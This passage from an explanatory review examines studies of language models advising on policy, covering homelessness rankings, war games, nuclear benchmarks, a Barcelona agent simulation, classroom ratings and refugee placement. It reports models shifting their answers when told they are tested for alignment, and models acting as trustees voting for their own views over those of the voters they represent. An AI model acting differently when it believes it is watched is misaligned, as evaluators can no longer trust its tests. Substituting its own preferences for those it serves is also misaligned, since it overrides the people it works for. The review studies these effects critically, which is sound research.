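where u₀ is the score for the first five years and α is the weight on the future. Suppose that "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while "no" scores 60 and then 50. With α at 1, every period counts equally, and "yes" wins by 340 to 310. With α at 0.2, the first few years dominate, and "no" wins by about 72 to 55.

Fulay and colleagues also asked each of four models for its own view of each proposal. On contested issues, a model's votes moved towards its own view when it acted as a trustee and gave the long term a high weight. GPT-4o's votes agreed with its own view 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. On whether the government should provide or pay for housing for homeless people, agreement rose from 64% to 100%. The change was largest for votes cast on behalf of Republican voters, which matched the models'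 views 19% of the time under delegates and nearly 62% under trustees.

On five issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, models' votes were generally closer to the experts' view when the models acted as trustees. Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off between better-informed decisions on these issues and more bias on contested ones. But the models' own views matched the expert consensus on all five issues, so both effects could come from trustees voting for whatever the model already favoured. Testing a model on an issue where it disagrees with the experts would show whether acting as a trustee moves its votes towards the expert consensus or towards its own view.

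The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or the trustees served their interests. Still, the result matters for homelessness policy because practical reason, one of the goods the experts favoured, means being able to plan one's own life. A non-profit that asks a model what would be best for its clients may get the model's view of a good life rather than the clients' view.

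### War games before and since

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with a much larger group of experts than the later homelessness study did. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played a war game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game. Over two moves, each team could choose from 21 actions, ranging from diplomacy to military strikes.

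As with policy rankings, the models' overall pattern of choices was similar to the experts', but they often chose particular actions more or less frequently than the experts did. These differences were greater for the newer models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

The game also shows that sharing priorities isn't enough to produce the same decisions. The instructions gave the teams three goals in order of importance: protect American service members, limit damage to the aircraft carrier group and avoid escalation. Lamparth and colleagues compared simulations with and without these goals and found that adding them made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. Adding them didn't have this effect on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but it did make both less likely to hold fire until fired upon. The models apparently differed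 in how they tried to achieve the same goals.

Telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or that every player was an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change their choices. The simulated players also rarely disagreed. A model that can't represent such extreme differences between people is unlikely to represent the subtler differences between two experts on homelessness.

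Those models are now old, but the behavior of newer ones is also hard to describe with a single set of priorities. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. They escalated despite the taboo against nuclear weapons. Under pressure they sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw.

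*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on the model. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation, but none did on whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons. Even on escalation, each model gave the same answer on all five runs for only 43% of prompts, on average.

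Jensen and colleagues also describe earlier research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether a language's cultural associations can make models more restrained. The difference between languages makes it somewhat more plausible that training text shapes what models put first, and it strengthens the case for testing the Barcelona scenarios in Catalan and Spanish.

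The clearest evidence that models' apparent priorities can change comes from another conjoint experiment, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). It asked 20 recent models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to start a war. The forecasts they were given varied in the chance of success, domestic support, economic cost, and civilian and military victims. An earlier experiment, *The Prompt War* (2025), found that models gave great weight to public support and the chance of victory when deciding whether to intervene militarily.

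In half of the 2026 trials, the prompt began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". With it, average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, that number fell to eight, and civilian victims had the largest effect on the other 12. This shift was mostly because success and domestic support mattered less. The weight on civilian victims did not clearly increase once Chupilkin adjusted for the lower scores.

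The stated facts were identical in both conditions, so different beliefs about the forecasts can't easily explain the change. Most of these models put different things first in the two conditions, so a researcher who saw only one would have been wrong about the other. The homelessness prompts didn't mention a test of values, but the one for the GPT models included an instruction to consider which capabilities each policy would restore. Running GPT-4.1 again without that instruction would show how much of its apparent preference for physical safety came from the prompt.

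## Whether the expert or the model is right

When GPT-4.1 and an expert choose different policies, the expert may be wrong. A city wants a policy that works. Researchers use agreement with experts as a stand-in for that because they can collect rankings in weeks, while the effects of a housing policy take years to appear.

### Matching, persuading and getting results

A model's recommendation can be judged by whether it matches the choice an expert would have made, whether experts who read it find it persuasive, or whether it leads to better outcomes than the alternatives.

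A recommendation can persuade an expert without matching the choice she would have made herself. Suppose a Barcelona expert would choose the Housing First flats, but a model recommends the container homes, with a budget and a timetable. She rates this proposal above a colleague's two vague paragraphs in favour of the flats. Neither her original choice nor her rating settles whether the containers would leave more people with a decent home in five years' time.

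Scoring a model by how well it matches an expert rewards it for repeating her mistakes and penalises it for noticing something she missed. Scoring it by whether it persuades her gives it credit for good ideas that hadn't occurred to her, but also for confident writing. Scoring it by outcomes is closest to what the city wants, though someone still has to decide which outcomes count. Judging by outcomes also takes many cases, because a sensible policy can fail through bad luck.

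### How the Barcelona simulation works

Le Coz and colleagues tried to estimate outcomes with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple agents follow rules. They ran it on three Barcelona scenarios where GPT-4.1 and the expert had different first choices, including the dilemma over 24 million euros of European recovery money.

The simulation has 80 agents. Each has a satisfaction level from 0 to 1 for 14 needs, in four categories from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation:

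- physiological: food, shelter, sleep and health
- safety: clothing, financial security, employment and education
- belonging: family, friendship and intimacy
- esteem: freedom, status and self-esteem

A table links these needs to 11 actions, such as going to a grocery shop, begging or visiting a reception centre. Each entry is a number from 0 to 1 for how much an action does for a need. The simulation then runs hour by hour:

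1. The agent finds its least satisfied need.
2. It takes the action with the highest number for that need. For food, the grocery shop has 1.0, stealing has 0.7 and the reception centre has 0.5.
3. Its satisfaction for that need rises by 0.7 times the number in the table, up to a maximum of 1.
4. Its other needs decay slightly, and the next hour begins.

After 1,450 steps, or about two months, the researchers average the satisfaction levels of the homeless agents.

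To simulate a policy, the researchers gave its text to the model DeepSeek-R1 and told it to adjust the table. It had to change at least two to four entries, usually by 0.01 to 0.03. They then ran the simulation ten times with the original table and ten times with the new one.

These adjustments are small. Only the reception centre provides shelter, with a value of 0.7, so one visit raises an agent's shelter level from 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. If a policy raises the value in the table to 0.73, the same visit raises the level to 0.81.

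The table below gives the change in average satisfaction under each policy, compared with no policy.

| Scenario | First choice of | Physiological | Safety | Belonging | Esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (recovery money) | GPT-4.1 | +0.019 | +0.032 | +0.021 | +0.037 |
| 1 (recovery money) | Expert | −0.004 | +0.026 | −0.036 | +0.027 |
| 3 | GPT-4.1 | +0.012 | +0.031 | +0.012 | +0.036 |
| 3 | Expert | +0.011 | +0.030 | +0.009 | +0.035 |
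| 5 | GPT-4.1 | +0.014 | +0.031 | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| 5 | Expert | +0.002 | +0.029 | −0.016 | +0.033 |

GPT-4.1's policy does better than the expert's in all twelve comparisons, and Le Coz and colleagues write that the model's policies seem to show "superior overall balance". The largest gap is in scenario 1, where belonging rose by 0.021 under the model's policy and fell by 0.036 under the expert's.

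The paper tests each policy for significance against no policy, but doesn't test the model's policy against the expert's. The averages and the spread between runs still allow a rough comparison. In scenarios 1 and 5, most of the gaps between the two policies are too large to be chance variation between runs, while in scenario 3 the policies are indistinguishable.

### How far to trust the simulation

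The ten runs account for chance inside the simulation, but not for the translation. DeepSeek-R1 determined what each policy would do for homeless people, and all ten runs of a policy apparently used the same altered table. Another translation might have reversed the order. DeepSeek-R1 may also share some of GPT-4.1's assumptions about what helps, since language models tended to make similar choices on this benchmark. If so, the simulation partly measures agreement between the two models.

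DeepSeek-R1 was also not allowed to return the table unchanged, and the prompt described the changes as boosts, so a useless policy would probably have looked helpful. All six policies raised safety by about 0.03 and esteem by 0.03 to 0.04, which is suspiciously uniform for different policies in three dilemmas.

One possible cause is that small changes can redirect many agents at once. In the original table, begging and investing in education both have a value of 0.5 for financial security. Adding 0.01 to education breaks the tie, and every agent short of money may then choose education. The cap of 0.03 on changes to the table therefore doesn't limit how much behaviour changes. The fall in belonging under the expert's policy may have come from agents spending their hours differently, rather than from any judgment that the policy would isolate people. Random changes of the same size would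 show how much of the effect is unrelated to the policies.

The table is a poor fit for housing policy. None of the 11 actions is living in a flat. Agents can satisfy their need for sleep only by sleeping on the street, and no action helps meet their need for family. Begging does as much for an agent's status as education does. The choice between container homes and permanent flats has to be represented as a few small adjustments to entries like these. The number of people a policy houses, whether 92 or 600, can affect the results only through the size of those adjustments. The container homes would take up to eighteen months to open, but the simulation covers only two months.

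It also doesn't measure the goods on which GPT-4.1 and the experts seemed to differ. The experts leaned towards practical reason and affiliation, but the 14 needs don't include planning one's own life, and belonging covers only part of affiliation. GPT-4.1 leaned towards protection from physical harm, but "safety" here means clothes, money, work and education, not freedom from assault. Even with no policy, the homeless agents averaged about 0.96 out of 1 for safety.

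The simulation can show what follows from a given set of assumptions. That could be useful if local experts filled in the table themselves, without knowing who had chosen which policy, and the researchers checked whether the result held despite the experts' disagreements. The researchers could also simulate an old policy whose effects in Barcelona are known. With three scenarios and one translator, the present result demonstrates a method but is very weak evidence that GPT-4.1 was right.

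A more realistic simulation isn't necessarily more reliable. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) examines language models that simulate people's answers in social science experiments. Models whose answers looked about equally realistic could differ widely in how accurately they estimated an intervention's effect. Choosing prompts that made the answers more realistic made the estimates worse.

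### Classroom ratings and what pupils learned

Education offers a better test because researchers have both experts' judgments and a later outcome for the same cases. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) uses mathematics lessons from fourth- and fifth-grade classes in four American school districts. Trained raters had scored the teaching from videos. Sixteen language models also scored it, from transcripts, on aspects such as how well the teacher managed behaviour or dealt with pupils' mistakes.

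The outcome was each teacher's "value added", an estimate of how much more the pupils learned in a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict. Hardy and Kim used Kendall's tau to compare the models' scores with the experts' scores and with the value-added estimates.

The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. A model's scores for different aspects of teaching were also more correlated than an expert's, as if they all reflected one general impression of the lesson. Hardy and Kim suggest that models may respond to things like fluency and participation, which are only loosely related to learning.

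Models that agreed more with the experts did not agree more with pupils' learning gains. In many cases their agreement with the gains was lower, and often it was negative, meaning they tended to give higher scores to lessons by teachers whose pupils learned less.

Combining models usually helps when they make different mistakes, because the mistakes cancel out. Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models that did better on tests of teaching knowledge. For the handling of pupils' mistakes, the typical tau with learning gains fell from about −0.15 to −0.28. When they counted only the transcripts on which three models gave identical scores, tau for behaviour management fell below −0.2. The models evidently shared their mistakes, so combining them made the errors worse. This is a reason not to treat the similar choices of the six homelessness models as independent evidence for a policy.

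The experts' scores were positively but weakly correlated with learning gains. Tau was 0.12 for precise use of mathematical language, 0.07 for managing behaviour, and 0.02 for both classroom dialogue and dealing with mistakes. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that the scores put 53 or 54 out of 100 pairs of lessons in the same order as the gains. One would expect a weak correlation when a score covers a few minutes of one lesson and the gains cover a whole year.

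This faint relationship explains how a model can move closer to the experts without moving closer to the outcome. For ordinary correlations, let *a* be the correlation between model and expert, and *b* the correlation between expert and outcome. The correlation between model and outcome can then be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.1, the model's correlation with the outcome can be anywhere from −0.81 to 0.91, so we can infer almost nothing about whether the model is right from its agreement with the expert. The correlation is certain to be positive only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1.

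In the first version of the homelessness study, GPT-4.1's rankings had a tau of 0.20 with the Johannesburg expert's. Suppose, generously, that the expert's rankings correlate at 0.9 with what would work best. If we treat tau as an ordinary correlation, GPT-4.1's own correlation with what would work best could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.61. The extremes are unlikely, because rankings that agree often reflect the same good reasons, but the agreement alone can't rule them out.

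In the classrooms, the experts are still a better guide than the models. They did slightly better than chance at identifying effective teaching, while the models often did worse. Even so, agreement with experts is a poor way to certify a model.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to the models, which had only transcripts. Unlike a video, a transcript may not show whether pupils are listening. Hardy and Kim concluded that the task was possible from text alone after running smaller language models that other researchers had developed for it. Still, we can't tell how much better the sixteen models would have done with video. Those models are also well behind current ones. Value-added scores are noisy estimates that cover only what the tests measure. Hardy and Kim found that the choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variation in error and the choice of prompt for about 2%, so they doubt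 that switching either would reliably help. That applies to the models they tested, and later ones could be different.

### Advice on China's social security

In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (Ke, Zhou and Zhao, 2025), three experts compared policy recommendations by researchers and by models without knowing who wrote them. The study took ten papers from a leading Chinese journal on social security and removed their policy recommendations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each read the rest of each paper and wrote their own. For each paper, the experts then ranked the three sets of recommendations, shown in random order, and wrote comments on them.

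DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine of the ten papers and second for the other, which the human authors won. GPT-4o came last for nine.

The experts' comments help explain the result. They praised DeepSeek-R1 for specific measures, clear targets and coordination between departments. For a paper on delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1 proposed that riders earning less than 60% of the local average wage pay pension contributions on a reduced base, and it set out a timetable for the reforms. The paper itself proposed a more general system of tiers. But the experts also found that DeepSeek-R1's plans tended to cost more, carry more risk and face more resistance than the human ones.

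That is an odd profile for a winner, because cost and resistance often decide whether a policy happens. Readers can admire an ambitious plan without having to fund it. DeepSeek-R1's proposal for the riders included its own feasibility assessment, which described the fiscal cost as controllable.

An expert may also rank first a recommendation that she would not have made herself. In the homelessness study, the experts ranked the options before they could see GPT-4.1's answers, so a match meant that both had arrived at the same policy. In the Chinese study, the experts chose among three pieces of writing. An expert might put DeepSeek-R1's first because it contains a good idea she would never have had, which would be an advantage over a model that only matches her. She might also prefer it because it is more detailed, while still thinking that a different policy would be best.

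Ke and colleagues made the formats more alike by condensing the human authors' paragraphs into bullet points. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the bullet points, and people checked that the meaning hadn't changed. But condensing can remove the reasons and qualifications that make a human recommendation convincing, and DeepSeek-R1's own text didn't need condensing. The experts may also have recognised some of the papers, which had appeared in the field's main journal the year before.

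A better design would have experts choose a policy before reading the model's recommendation, then choose again afterward. Researchers could then measure how often the experts' first choices match the model's and how often its recommendation changes their minds. This design still wouldn't measure the policies' outcomes, and nobody has tried out the recommendations in the Chinese study.

### Forecasts and a trial with real outcomes

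Some recent research compares models' forecasts with actual results instead of with experts' judgment. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans researchers had registered for their studies, most of them randomised trials, and asked the models to forecast the effects. The results became public only after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions about 21 papers, with a typical error of 0.053 standard deviations. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a typical error of 0.082.

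If a model and an expert disagree about a fact, such as how many rooms a housing grant will provide, a record of accurate forecasts is a reason to listen to whoever has it. Vivalt compared the models with simple statistical rules, though, so the results don't establish that the models would forecast better than a local expert. Forecasts also can't settle disagreements about values, such as how many prevented assaults a room is worth.

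*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested whether language models could reproduce the results of two vaccination trials, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden, using related studies and a small pilot sample. The models didn't reproduce how the interventions had changed people's behaviour. They also improved the precision of the trials' estimates no more than a simple regression with four items did. Forecasting an average effect from a detailed plan may be easier than simulating the people in a trial, which is closer to what the Barcelona simulation does.

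A Swiss trial measured what happened when officials used an algorithm's advice. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, worked with the Swiss migration authority on about 2,000 refugee cases, each an individual or a family. For a random half of the cases, an algorithm recommended the canton that would best serve overall employment. For the other half, the recommended canton was chosen at random. Both halves had the same quotas for each canton, so the algorithm couldn't succeed by sending more people to places with more jobs. Placement officers made the final decision without knowing whether a recommendation came from the algorithm or the random draw.

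Over three years, refugees in the random-draw group worked in 22.3% of months, or about eight months in total. The algorithm's recommendations added 2.2 percentage points, or a little over three weeks. That estimate is quite uncertain, with a range from almost nothing to 4.3 points. People who arrived after the worst of the pandemic had a larger gain of 3.9 points, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

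This is good evidence that a computer can find useful matches between people and places. But the tool was a prediction algorithm trained on the employment records of earlier refugees, so the result isn't evidence about language models. GPT-4.1 had no comparable record of what had happened to homeless people in Barcelona. The algorithm was also compared with a random draw under quotas, not with an officer's best judgment, so the result doesn't show that it can beat an expert.

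A city could run the missing comparison for decisions about individual households. When more families qualify for support than it can help at once, a caseworker and a model could each recommend a type of support for each family within the same budget. The city would choose at random which recommendation to follow, then check a year later who was still housed. Only families for whom the recommendations differed would help show whether the caseworker or the model was right, for the same reason that boundary regret is zero when new information leaves the best action unchanged. It is much harder to test the choice of a single policy for the whole of Barcelona this way, because one city provides no comparison group.
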